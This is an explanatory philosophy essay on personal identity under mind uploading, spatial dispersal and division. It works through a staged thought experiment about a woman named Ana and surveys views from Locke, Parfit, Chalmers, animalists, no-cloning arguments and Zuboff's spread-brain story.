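# Personal identity when a human mind is moved to a new substrate, spread across space and divided

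## The question and the concepts it needs

In philosophy, personal identity concerns what it takes for someone who exists now to be the same individual as someone who exists at another time. Plato approached the question in the *Phaedo* through a discussion of death. John Locke gave it most of its modern form in a chapter he added to the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. Much of the work since then relies on imagined cases, such as brain transplants, duplicating machines and a prince's consciousness in a cobbler's body. These cases separate things that ordinarily stay together, chiefly a person's body, memories and stream of experience.

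In a longer case of the same kind, surgeons replace one neuron in the brain of a woman called Ana with a device that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. They go on, neuron by neuron, until only devices are left. This is stage 1 of the case. A mind's *substrate* is the physical material and machinery that carries it, and Ana's mind now has a new one.

At stage 2 engineers move the devices apart, first across a planet and then between stars, and long-distance links carry the signals that used to cross a few centimetres of tissue. At stage 3 the distances are so great that the links are too slow to hold the whole process together, so regional groups of devices run on their own and exchange summaries. At stage 4 some of the groups partly rejoin, and there may then be no definite answer to how many minds there are. At stage 5 no group represents itself as Ana, or as one being at all. Experiences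 may still occur in the groups, but nothing there represents them as belonging to a single subject.

Ana's story combines a change of material, a change of distance, a loss of connection and a loss of self-representation. A single verdict on the whole story would be of little use because it would not show which changes justified it.

### Three questions about the later being

Each stage raises three questions. The first is whether the later being is numerically the same person as Ana, meaning that the two are one individual. The second is whether it has *what matters in survival*, a technical phrase for whatever makes it reasonable to care about a future being as one cares about one's own future. The third is whether its existence is good enough to choose. People confuse these questions because in ordinary life the first two almost always have the same answer.

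A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* helps to separate them. Surgeons are going to put one person's brain into another person's head, and neither person has any say in the matter. The person who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of the two pays a large sum beforehand. If both are entirely selfish, which of them has a reason to pay? The answer identifies who has a selfish reason to care about the person who wakes up. It settles who that person is only if such concern always follows identity, which Derek Parfit, among others, denied. Having a selfish reason to care about a life also doesn't make that life good. The payer's reason is urgent because the life after the operation will be dreadful, whereas a stranger's happy old age is an excellent life in which nobody else has a selfish stake.

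Identity may also hold without what matters. In *Persistence Without Personhood*, Gottlieb (2021) imagines a man named John who dies and whose stream of consciousness continues in an afterlife. The being who wakes there has experiences but no beliefs, desires, intentions or memories, and it cannot report or think about anything it sees or tastes. Gottlieb counts this being as John but denies that John, before his death, has reason to look ahead to its future as his own. Gottlieb assumes without argument that each of us is fundamentally a subject of experience who lasts as long as the stream continues. Someone who rejects this assumption will not accept that John has survived. But the case is still coherent, so a person can hold without contradiction that the being is John and that it lacks what matters to John.

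The identity question is whether anything that exists at the later stage is Ana, whether or not it is then a person. This is a question about numerical identity, which concerns whether she still exists. When friends say that a man is "not the same person" since his divorce, they mean that his character has changed, and they assume that he still exists. The question refers to "anything" rather than "any person" because the later being may not be a person. Philosophers ask whether each of us was once an embryo, or could live on in an irreversible vegetative state, and on most definitions neither an embryo nor a human being in that state is a person. A question only about persons would leave out such cases. Some philosophers hold that whatever is a person must be one for as long as it exists. Others think that "person" works more like "student", a word for something one can stop being and go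 on living. The wording of the question should not settle this dispute, because that would also settle stage 5 before we had examined it.

### What numerical identity requires

Qualitative identity is a matter of sharing properties, and it comes in degrees. Two poodles are alike in more ways than a poodle and a Great Dane. Numerical identity is the relation that "everything has to itself and to nothing else", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity*. A perfect replica of Ana would be qualitatively identical to her when it was made, but not numerically identical, because there would be two of them.

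The logic of identity rests on two principles. Everything is identical with itself (reflexivity), and if *a* = *b*, then whatever is true of *a* is true of *b* (Leibniz's Law). Leibniz's Law allows for change. A grey-haired woman and a brown-haired child can be one individual, because it is true of that individual that her hair was brown then and is grey now.

It also follows that identity is symmetric and transitive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* points out. If *a* = *b*, then whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. Since *a* is identical with *a*, *b* is also identical with *a*, which shows symmetry. If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then whatever is true of *b* is true of *c*. Since *a* is identical with *b*, *a* is also identical with *c*, which shows transitivity.

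Numerical identity is one-to-one. If two later beings, B and C, were both identical with Ana, they would be identical with each other, so there would be only one later being. By the same reasoning, two earlier people cannot both be identical with one later person.

These facts constrain any account of survival. On one proposal, a past person is you if and only if you can remember an experience she had. A student pays a library fine, and as a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it. As an old woman she remembers her legal career but nothing from her student days. The proposal then implies that the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman. This is impossible because identity is transitive, so identity cannot consist in direct memory. For Ana, the problem arises when the groups separate at stage 3. If two groups have equally good claims to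 be her, they cannot both be her.

### What it might take to persist

A *persistence condition* states what it takes for a person existing now to be the same individual as someone or something existing at another time. The proposed conditions fall into five families.

Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century favour some form of *psychological continuity*. A later being is psychologically connected with Ana as she is now if its mental states result largely from hers, for example if it remembers what she did or still holds one of her beliefs. Psychological continuity is a chain of overlapping connections of this kind, in memory, intention, belief and character, so a later being can be continuous with Ana without being directly connected with her. Defenders of the view disagree about which causes count. Some would accept a machine that copied the state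 of one brain into another, while others would require a physical link. Many also exclude branching, so that a later being is Ana only if no other being is continuous with her at that time.

*Animalism* is the view that each of us is a human organism and lasts exactly as long as that organism does. Animalists can still allow that some persons, such as robots or angels, might not be animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) describes two views of what keeps an organism in existence. Eric Olson and Peter van Inwagen hold that life processes such as metabolism, breathing and blood circulation must continue. David Mackie and others hold that the body need only keep most of the organisation that fits it for life, so a person can go on existing for a while as a corpse.

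According to the *phenomenal continuity* view, Ana goes where her stream of experience goes. In *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, Dainton and Bayne offered this as a replacement for the usual appeal to memories, beliefs and intentions. Most versions require only that the capacity for consciousness continues, because people survive dreamless sleep. In *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, Duncan (2019) describes a disagreement about how rich the experience has to be. Some defenders require fairly sophisticated experience, while Dainton and Bayne think a few basic bodily feelings would be enough.

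*Narrative* views tie a person to the story of a life. In Marya Schechtman's 1996 version, being a person involves having a sense of oneself in which experiences and actions belong to an unfolding story. By 2014 Schechtman no longer required the ability to tell or grasp such a story. As she explained in the niin & näin interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, she now asked for the unity of a whole life through time, which she compared to the unfolding of a piece of music. Some narrative theorists want to explain what makes someone the particular sort of individual she is, and don't mean to answer the question of numerical identity.

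The remaining views appeal to *souls or further facts*. Plato, Descartes and Leibniz thought each of us is an immaterial thing without parts, and Richard Swinburne thought we are each a compound of such a soul and an organism. Anticriterialism, which Trenton Merricks has defended most clearly, need not involve souls. On this view, physical and psychological continuity are evidence that someone has persisted, but they do not always guarantee it and may not even be necessary. Its opposite is *reductionism about persons*, according to which a person's existence consists in a brain, a body and related mental events, with no further fact.

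### Minds, subjects, persons and self-concepts

Stages 2 and 3 of Ana's story differ in kind, not degree. A *dispersed* mind has physical parts that are far from one another. A *fragmented* mind is a system in which not all experiences are had together, wherever its parts are.

*What is the Unity of Consciousness?* (Bayne and Chalmers, 2003) gives the standard definition of experiences "had together". Someone who sees a red book while hearing birds sing has an experience of each, and there is also something it is like to have both at once. Experiences related in this way have *phenomenal unity*. The paper distinguishes this from *access unity*, which experiences have when their contents are jointly available for report, reasoning and the control of action. Observers can test access unity by checking what a system can report and combine, but they have to infer from this whether its experiences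 are phenomenally unified.

The definition does not mention place, and Bayne and Chalmers say that the unity they have in mind does not require a single area or mechanism in the brain. So the definition does not rule out unity in a dispersed mind. Whether distance makes unity impossible in practice is a question for physics and neuroscience. A compact mind may also be fragmented. Some researchers believe that cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of a brain produces two separate streams of experience inside one skull, though others read the same evidence differently.

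Here, a *conscious subject* is a bundle of experiences all unified with one another, or whatever has that bundle. The definition allows for both because philosophers disagree about whether experiences need an owner beyond the bundle. Bayne and Chalmers discuss the thesis that all the experiences a subject has at one time are necessarily unified, and a drawback of this definition is that it makes the thesis true by stipulation. Bayne wants the thesis to be a substantive claim, so he takes a subject to be an animal of some sort. It is also uncertain whether unity is confined to a single subject. Roelofs (2016) examined three arguments against unity between the experiences of distinct subjects and found at least two of them avoidable. The bundle definition is more useful for Ana's case because by stage 3 there is no animal left by which to count subjects.

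A *self-concept* is a being's representation of itself as one individual with a past and a future. Madden (2024) observes in *Personal Identity and the Self* that the word "self" can mean the thing one is or, in cognitive science, one's representation of that thing. Ana could lose her self-concept while whatever it represented continued to exist.

*Person* is harder to define, because the definition decides some of the cases. For Locke, a person is a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places, so a being without a self-concept cannot be a person. For Gottlieb, a person is a being whom others can hold to account for its actions and for whom concern about its own future is rational. Madden notes a looser modern use in which "person" just means a human being, self-conscious or not. In this use, a human being who lost their self-concept would still be a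 person.

A being might lose one of these things and keep another. Gottlieb's John, in the afterlife, is a conscious subject but has no self-concept and is not a person in Gottlieb's sense. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that a patient with divided hemispheres typically has two subjects and is one person. If so, a person can outlast the unity of her experience. Dissociative identity disorder, where a patient shows two or more distinct identities, may be the opposite case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001), some theorists think the disorder disrupts the patient's consciousness of herself as a single subject, possibly while her experiences remain phenomenally unified. Both readings are disputed, and they show only that these combinations make sense and have serious defenders.

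A self-concept might remain even where there is no subject. A philosophical "zombie" is an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human being does but has no experience, and it would represent itself as someone with a past and a future just as a human being does. In a less exotic example, each of Ana's groups at stage 3 might still represent itself as the one and only Ana, although no single subject has all their experiences any longer. By stage 5 none of the groups represents itself this way, but a group whose own experiences are still unified is still a conscious subject.

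## Replacing the material of a mind

At stage 1 the surgeons replace Ana's neurons one at a time while the rest of her brain keeps working. They could have reached the same result by preserving the brain, slicing and scanning it, and building a network of devices from the scan. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) calls this method destructive scan-and-copy and reports that many people expect to survive gradual replacement but not the scan. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) discusses both methods as ways human beings might one day dispense with biology.

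### The teletransporter and the spectrum cases

In the teletransporter case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body and destroys the body. A machine on Mars then builds an exactly similar body out of new matter. Parfit writes in *The unimportance of identity* that some people who consider the case regard this as merely the fastest way of travelling, while others think the traveller is making a terrible mistake, because whoever wakes on Mars will be a mere replica.

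The two camps can agree on every detail of what happens, including that someone on Mars will have the traveller's memories and character but none of the traveller's old cells. Parfit thought that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival", although he accepted that a replica who coexists with the original is somebody else. His claim is about what matters in survival, so one can accept it and still deny that the traveller reaches Mars.

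In a reply to critics, Parfit (1987) again describes what he called the Physical Spectrum, a range of possible operations. Near one end, surgeons replace 1 per cent of the cells in his brain and body with exact duplicates. At the far end, they replace every cell. In every case, the person who wakes up is just like him. Almost everyone thinks he would survive the replacement of 1 per cent, and many think he would not survive the replacement of everything, since that amounts to teletransportation. But neighbouring operations differ by only a few cells, and it is hard to believe that so small a difference could determine whether he lives or dies.

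Parfit thought that in the middle of the range, "Will it be me?" is an empty question. If someone knew which cells the surgeons would replace and exactly what the resulting person would be like, there would be nothing further to find out. He rejected both the view that the patient survives every operation and the view that there is a sharp line which nobody could ever find.

Survival in every case seems a less natural answer once a similar series of changes is made to the mind. In the Psychological Spectrum, which Parfit adapted from Bernard Williams, the brain's matter stays in place while its memories change, a few at a time, into someone else's. The course notes for Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) point out that the two series support opposite conclusions. If a person survives every small change of memory, people seem to go with their bodies, whereas replacing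 the cells suggests that they go with their minds.

The Combined Spectrum changes both together. In the passage that the University of Notre Dame reproduces for students, the scientists at the far end destroy Parfit's brain and body and make a replica of Greta Garbo out of new organic matter. Hardly anyone would say that Parfit wakes up as Greta Garbo, yet each step is as small as before. So surviving each small change does not in general imply surviving them all. This defeats the simplest argument for Ana's survival, which is that no single neuron replacement could have killed her.

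Ana's case also differs from Parfit's in two ways. His surgeons replace cells with living duplicates, whereas her devices share only the inputs and outputs of the neurons they replace. His spectrum is a range of separate operations, each done all at once, whereas she undergoes a single process in which new parts work for a time beside old ones.

### Whether the devices would support experience

If the finished network feels nothing, most of what Ana cared about is gone, whether or not the network is still Ana. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that it would feel just what she would have felt. His principle of organisational invariance holds that any system with the same fine-grained pattern of causal relations among its parts, inputs and outputs as a conscious system has the same kind of experiences. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine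 everything the system is disposed to do. He proposes the principle as a law of nature and accepts that a world where it fails is conceivable.

Chalmers argues by contradiction, supposing that Robot, a silicon system organised exactly as he is, has no experience at all. Replacing his neurons one at a time gives a series of systems between him and Robot, all of which behave identically. At a basketball game, Chalmers has a throbbing headache and sees bright red and yellow uniforms, while Robot, in the same seat, experiences nothing. Somewhere along the series, experience must therefore either disappear suddenly or fade.

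If experience vanishes suddenly during the replacement, then replacing a single neuron extinguishes a whole field of vivid experience, and Chalmers knows of no fundamental law with a discontinuity like that. If experience fades gradually, then Joe, a system halfway through the replacement, perhaps sees tepid pink and hears a distant rumble. Joe still exclaims about the bright uniforms, because his organisation is the same as before. He is awake, attentive and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this much less plausible than the alternative, that experience never fades and Robot, the fully silicon system, is conscious.

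*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) gives a simpler version of Chalmers's argument, in which one replacement makes no difference to experience, so billions make none either. This version has the same weakness as the puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap. Chalmers avoids it by allowing that experience might fade gradually and objecting instead to what the intermediate cases would have to be like.

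John Searle was willing to accept those middle cases. He imagined a patient who is going blind as silicon replaces his neurons and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient could correspond to this horror, because the remaining neurons are among those that supported the ordinary beliefs and are doing what they always did. Another thought experiment concerns the kind of experience the patient has. Surgeons install a silicon duplicate of one part of the brain beside the original, with a switch between them. If silicon gave blue where neurons gave red, flipping the switch back and forth would make the patient's experience alternate between the two colours without the patient ever noticing.

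*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) gives the best recent defence of the view that consciousness needs living tissue. Mogensen suggests that consciousness may be a certain organisation of neural tissue, as water is liquid H2O, so that the same organisation in another material would not be consciousness. Each total experience may also be one brain-wide pattern of activity. If so, the pattern never changes as the surgeons replace the tissue, but it becomes unclear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace tiny pieces with gold. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anybody else.

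On this account, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other, such as seeing pink. There is no neuron whose removal definitely ended his experience, and no conscious being is badly mistaken about what it feels. If the surgeons replaced all the visual neurons first, however, Joe would seem to be left hearing the crowd and unaware that he is blind. To rule this out, Mogensen adds that the parts of the pattern produce experience only as parts of the whole, so Joe cannot lose his sight and keep his hearing.

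That position is coherent, but it has two debatable commitments. The first is that it can be indeterminate whether something is conscious. Chalmers, among others, doubts this, and Mogensen answers that consciousness presumably evolved by small steps, which makes borderline cases likely. The second, holism about the brain, is an empirical conjecture. Mogensen's account gives no positive evidence that neurons are necessary for consciousness, but it shows that someone who thinks they are need not accept either of Chalmers's absurd results. Chalmers's original argument has another weakness. Anyone who thinks Robot's reports are worthless already distrusts reports that silicon produces. Since silicon produces part of Joe's reports, such a person will not be greatly shocked if Joe is wrong.

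Even if Chalmers's argument succeeds, it doesn't settle whether the person after the operation is Ana. His principle concerns kinds of experience, and a second network of the same design would have the same kinds of experience without being her. A defender of phenomenal continuity must also claim that her stream of consciousness continues through the operation. Gradual replacement makes this plausible, since nearly all of the machinery is running at every moment. In scan-and-copy, the original machinery stops permanently and a different machine starts later.

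### Speed, distance and size

Wiley and Koene respond to the view that Ana would survive only the gradual procedure, even if both procedures worked perfectly. To remove irrelevant differences, they suppose that both produce the same object, down to the last atom. They then describe an intermediate procedure, instantaneous replacement, in which billions of artificial neurons enter the brain, each learns to mimic the neuron beside it, and a master switch makes them all take over at once.

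Scan-and-copy differs from instantaneous replacement mainly in distance, because the new network is across the room instead of microns away. Corabi and Schneider, whom Wiley and Koene quote, object that a person cannot jump from a brain to a computer without passing through the places between. Wiley and Koene answer that gradual replacement also involves jumps. A device cannot occupy exactly the same place as the neuron it replaces, so each neuron's function jumps some 10 to 100 microns, and the jumps across a whole brain add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. Anyone who accepts jumps of microns but not metres must either name a limit or say that identity blends, so that a copy slightly farther away is 80 per cent Ana and 20 per cent someone new, although both copies have the same atoms in the same arrangement.

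Instantaneous replacement differs from gradual replacement in speed, and the same dilemma arises again. Even gradual replacement would be fast. Surgeons working continuously would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second to finish in 100 days, and a million every second to finish in a day. Chalmers had already argued by varying the speed of replacement. Wiley and Koene vary distance as well and conclude that the procedures at the two extremes must have the same status, so Ana survives either both or neither.

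The step about distance is convincing, since it is hard to see why a few metres should matter in themselves. The step about speed is weaker because "speed" covers both the number of neurons in a batch and the wait before the next batch. Suppose neurons need roughly a tenth of a second to exchange signals with the rest of the brain. In the one-day operation, about 100,000 of Ana's 86 billion neurons are replaced in that time, fewer than one in 800,000, so each new device joins a brain that has barely changed during the exchange. Now suppose the surgeons replace half the brain at once, wait ten years and replace the other half. The average rate is below 300 neurons a second, far lower than in the one-day operation, but each replacement removes half of a working brain.

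A defender of gradual replacement should care more about overlap, meaning whether new parts spend time working with old ones, than about speed. Instantaneous replacement has no overlap, which is a principled reason to treat it differently. How much overlap is enough will be vague, but the same is true of ordinary things. A house survives if its owners renew it beam by beam over a century, but not if they demolish it and rebuild to the same plan. This holds even if the two results would match atom for atom, so for houses, the same product can differ in status depending on how it was made.

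Wiley and Koene have two replies. First, they say that no measurement could detect a link between identity and the pace of replacement, so the simpler theory leaves it out. But a house's history can be detected, although not by inspecting the house. Second, they reject the comparison with heaps, because everyone agrees that a heap differs from a grain, but the dispute is over whether the two procedures differ. The house example gives a reason, which the heap comparison lacks, to think that such procedures can differ.

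Wiley and Koene's argument is stronger on the question of what matters. Someone who thinks the overlap carries Ana's stream of experience across can explain why she should care whether her devices spent a moment beside neurons that were about to be replaced. Someone who relies only on the analogy with houses cannot, since nobody's interest in having a house depends on whether its beams once touched older beams. To support their claim that Ana survives both procedures, they appeal to books and songs, which remain one work through many copies. But a book can be in two places at once, and claiming the same of a person is a large further step.

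### The animal and its brain

Animalists start from the living animal in Ana's chair rather than from her mind. It has a working brain, and healthy adult human animals seem to think. If Ana is something other than this animal, then two thinkers are sitting there with the same thoughts. The animal would also meet Locke's definition of a person, so some persons would last as long as animals last, whatever happened to their memories. And Ana could not tell which of the two she was, because any reasoning that led her to conclude "I am not the animal" would lead the animal to the same conclusion. These problems disappear if Ana is the animal.

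The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main ways of resisting the argument. Sydney Shoemaker denies that human organisms think, because they have the wrong persistence conditions for it. That threatens to leave every organism, including dogs, without a mental life. Harold Noonan accepts that the animal thinks but holds that "I" refers only to things that persist by psychological continuity, so when the animal thinks "I am a person", the thought is about Ana. This removes the animal's error but still leaves two thinkers, Ana and the animal. Animalists can add that their view preserves the ordinary belief that each of us was once a foetus. Their opponents must give up that belief, because nobody is psychologically continuous with a twelve-week foetus.

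Animalism implies that scan-and-copy kills Ana at the outset, but it can allow her to survive while the devices are in her skull. If her heart, lungs and cells carry on, she is an animal with an artificial organ. An animalist who thinks that only a living brain can govern an organism's life would say that she dies during the replacement. On either view, Ana does not go with the devices if engineers take them out and run them elsewhere. If she is still alive, she stays behind with an empty head, or dies if her body cannot live without them. If surgeons go on to replace the rest of her body with machinery, her life processes end and she ceases to exist, however well the devices preserve her memories.

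That verdict has an awkward counterpart when the brain is living tissue. If surgeons put Ana's brain into another woman's empty head, the woman who wakes will remember Ana's life and answer to her name, but most animalists say she is the other woman with a new organ. They generally admit that this is hard to believe. In their defence, Paul Snowdon imagines a patient with a fatal tumour who can live only by receiving a donated brain and losing every memory and plan. It is not obvious that the patient would cease to exist, even if the new brain carried the donor's memories, so it is not obvious that a person must go wherever their brain goes.

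Some "new animalists" hold instead that the surgeons cut the organism down to the size of a brain, carry it across the room and give it new parts. Madden connects this kind of response with doubts about whether psychology is irrelevant to an organism's continued existence. On this view Ana would survive a transplant, but she would not survive stage 1 followed by removal from her body unless an organism could exist with no living parts.

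The thinking-parts objection is more troublesome, because it turns the animalist's best argument against animalism. If the animal thinks because it contains a working brain, then by the same reasoning its head and its upper half think too. The brain itself seems at least as well equipped to think as the whole animal. There are again too many thinkers in the chair, and an animalist has to explain why Ana is the whole animal and not one of its parts. Madden discusses a "minimal realizer" approach, which in effect looks for the least that is needed to produce the thought, which favours the brain. A "teleo-functionalist" approach looks at what mental activity is for. Perception, pain and planning guide the behaviour of the entire animal, so on this view the animal is what perceives and plans.

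If the thinker is the smallest thing that produces the thoughts, then after stage 1 the thinker is the network of devices, and asking whether it is the old thinker with new parts raises the same problem as the house. If the thinker is whatever the thinking serves, Ana remains the thinker as long as the devices run her living body. Neither answer settles whether she should care about a network that leaves without her. Even if animalism is right about identity, she might still have her old reasons for caring, provided Parfit was right that identity is not what matters.

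### The claim that conscious states cannot be copied

A different objection comes from physics. The no-cloning theorem states that no quantum operation can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The proof, which *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) outlines, is short. Take a machine that copies the states |0⟩ and |1⟩ into a blank register |R⟩, so that |0⟩|R⟩ becomes |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|R⟩ becomes |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum operations are linear. Given the mixed input a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, the machine must therefore produce

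a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩.

Two separate copies of the input would be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩.

The two results agree only if a or b is zero, which means the input was one of the states the machine was built to copy.

*Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) explains that the no-cloning theorem still allows a machine to copy known basis states, and to copy unknown states approximately, up to a certain accuracy. The theorem therefore rules out copying Ana's mind only if what makes her experiences hers depends on unknown quantum states in her brain, and an approximate copy of those states is not enough. If her mind depends only on which neurons fire and how strongly they connect, the theorem does not prevent copying it.

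Some theorists do assume that a mind depends at least partly on quantum states. Georgiev (2025), in *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness*, identifies conscious states with quantum states of the brain that nobody can observe, and concludes that no classical device could reproduce them. Gambini and Pullin (2025), in *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism*, tie a person's identity partly to an entangled quantum system coupled to the neurons. They acknowledge that their account requires such states to exist and last in the brain, and that these have yet to be found. There is also reason to doubt that a whole mind could be made only of quantum states. An agent who compares several plans has to use the same information more than once, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*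 presents this no-cloning rule as a serious constraint on any purely quantum agent.

Even if the assumption is granted, the no-cloning theorem does not forbid moving a mind. Quantum teleportation transfers a state exactly and destroys the original in the process. Gambini and Pullin accept that one person could have different matter at different times, but they rule out an exact copy made while the original remains. Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) treats teleportation as the best illustration of how no-cloning might matter to philosophy. On this view, a classical scan of Ana's brain would fail to move her mind, but a machine that teleported the right states into new matter could succeed.

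Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, argues that conscious states cannot be copied, without assuming that the mind depends on quantum mechanics. He assumes that a certain physical state is enough to produce a particular person, Alice, in a particular conscious state, and that whatever this state develops into will still be Alice. He then supposes that two copies exist so far apart that no signal can pass between them, and that they begin to have different experiences. Alice must experience at least one of the two, since each copy would be enough to continue her if the other did not exist. Knight denies that she experiences both, because what happens in one place cannot depend on events in the other. He also denies that she experiences only one, since nothing could select it, and under relativity there is no fact about which copy came first.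 Because computer programs can be copied, he concludes that they cannot produce conscious states.

The contradiction depends on the assumption that every continuation of the original state is the same person, Alice. Someone who thinks a person can divide will say two people exist once the experiences diverge, each of them continuing her. Knight sets such views aside because they presuppose copying, which he means to refute. But he himself assumes copying for the sake of argument, so his opponent may say what would follow from it. Gradual replacement makes no second copy, so Knight's conclusion applies to stage 1 only if Ana's devices run something that engineers could read out and run again elsewhere.

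If the devices work perfectly, Ana's body stays alive during gradual replacement and no rival copy exists, the theories imply the following.

| Theory | Gradual replacement | Scan, destroy and copy | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, any reliable cause | Ana survives | Ana survives | Whether the devices carry on her memories, beliefs and character |
| Psychological continuity, physical link required | Ana probably survives | Ana does not survive | Whether overlap between old and new parts is enough of a link |
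| Phenomenal continuity | Ana survives if the devices support experience | Ana probably does not survive | The fading-qualia argument, and whether a stream can restart in a new machine |
| Animalism | Ana survives while her body lives, but does not go with the devices | Ana does not survive | Whether the organism's life continues |
| Narrative views | Ana probably survives | Disputable | Whether one life can run through a break in the body |
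| Souls | Unknown | Unknown | Where the soul goes, which nobody can observe |
| Anticriterialism | Probably, but with no guarantee | Possible, on weaker evidence | Continuity counts as evidence of survival and does not constitute it |
| Parfit's reductionism | What matters survives, and "Is it Ana?" may be an empty question | What matters survives, about as well as in ordinary life | Psychological connections, whatever their cause |
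| Identity tied to quantum states | Ana survives only if the devices take over those states | A classical scan fails, though teleporting the states could succeed | Whether the brain contains such states at all |

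## Moving the parts of a mind far apart

At the end of stage 1, Ana's devices sit in her skull, where her neurons used to be. At stage 2, engineers take them out, replace each short connection with a radio or laser link, and move the devices to different cities. Suppose for now that every signal still arrives exactly when it would have before, which is possible over some distances because light travels much faster than nerve impulses. Each device then receives the same inputs at the same moments and gives the same outputs. The question is whether the added distance alone could break up Ana's mind or end her life.

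### Zuboff's spread brain

In Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), a disease is rotting all of a young man's body except his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and attach a machine that can make its neurons fire in any pattern. They accept what they call the neural theory of experience, which holds that the activity of a man's nervous system determines what he experiences. So they expect that if his neurons fire as they would if he were looking through a hole in a frozen pond, he will have that experience without any pond or eyes.

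One night a drunken watchman stumbles into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. Healing would take two months, so the friends plan to run a tiny wire between each pair of neurons that the accident separated. The friends had already decided that a body and a pond were dispensable, since these normally matter only by producing the right neural activity. One of them, Cassander, doubts that they can treat *proximity*, the closeness of the hemispheres, in the same way. He suggests that it might be an absolute condition of having a whole-brain experience. The others ask how the hemispheres would know, a question they repeat at every later step. They argue that the wires would make no difference to the neurons behind speech and thought, and that a mouth connected to the brain would report the same enjoyment.

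The friends reject the wires because they worry about timing. Impulses would take slightly longer than before to cross between the hemispheres, while impulses within each hemisphere kept their normal speed, and this would garble the overall pattern. Radio has the same defect. Bert, who proposed the wires, then suggests fixing a cartridge to each cut surface to play a prepared programme of the impulses that the other hemisphere would have sent. Each half would receive everything on time, and neither would affect the other. Cassander points out that the friends are now giving up *causal connection* as well.

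The friends soon drop other conditions too. If neither hemisphere affects the other, one laboratory can run its half of the pattern on one day and a second laboratory can run the other half on another day, which gives up *synchrony*. The friends also stop keeping the halves face to face, which gives up what Cassander calls *topology*. If the brain can be split into two pieces, it can also be split into four. Ten centuries later, billions of people across the galaxy each look after a single neuron in its own bath, and a cartridge fires it whenever the programme requires. By then the operators again fire the neurons in the right order, but nobody has asked why order should matter when so many other conditions do not.

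The operators also replace worn-out neurons with new ones of the same type, and so give up *neural identity*. One of them, Spoilar, has just replaced a neuron when a neighbour's bath breaks, minutes before the neighbour's neuron is due to fire. Spoilar's new neuron is of the same type, so it could be moved to take the other's place, but if place does not matter, it can stay where it is. By the same reasoning, one neuron of each type could fire repeatedly for all the others, and if repetition and order make no difference to a neuron, firing once would be enough. Neurons of every type already fire in ordinary heads, so the project adds nothing.

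A second operator, also named Spoilar, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument after vandals kill many of the neurons around his bath. He reasons that an operator stands beside every bath, and that each operator's head contains neurons of every sort, with perhaps millions of each sort firing at any moment. Everything the programme calls for is therefore already happening in those heads, or even in one of them.

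If so little is enough for any experience, then the second Spoilar's own experiences might consist of a cloud of unrelated firings like this. That would include the experiences that taught him people have brains, so those experiences would be no evidence that he has one. Yet that evidence was the only reason to accept the neural theory of experience, on which every step of the argument relied. Zuboff concludes that the theory undermines itself unless some of Cassander's conditions are restored.

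### Which condition to restore

Restoring proximity, the first condition to be dropped, does not stop the collapse. The second Spoilar notices that a single operator's head already contains all the required firings, close together. A stricter rule could demand the exact spacing and arrangement of the original brain, but its defenders would then have to explain why some departures from that arrangement are harmless, since brains differ in size and in the distances between their regions. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, raise this difficulty for anyone who thinks that moving a piece of brain away ends the experience.

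Restoring the requirement of causal connection blocks both Spoilars' arguments. If neurons realise an experience only by acting on one another in the right way, then a neuron in an operator's head contributes nothing to the young man's experience, because the neurons in the baths neither make it fire nor respond when it does. One neuron also could not stand in for all the others of its type, since each has its own place in the network of causes. The wires would have preserved all these causal relations, apart from a small delay, but the cartridges removed them.

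The friends missed this because their question cannot reveal it. On a single run, a neuron driven by a cartridge behaves just like one driven by its partner across the gap, so the wires, the cartridges and everything after them all pass the friends' test. A better test is to disturb one half and see what happens to the other. Warming the left bath until its neurons fire too fast changes the right hemisphere when the wires are in place, but when cartridges supply the impulses, the right hemisphere carries on as programmed. The man's own report is poor evidence for a similar reason. With wires, it depends on both halves, but with cartridges he would say he was having fun even if the hemisphere that didn't control his mouth had died.

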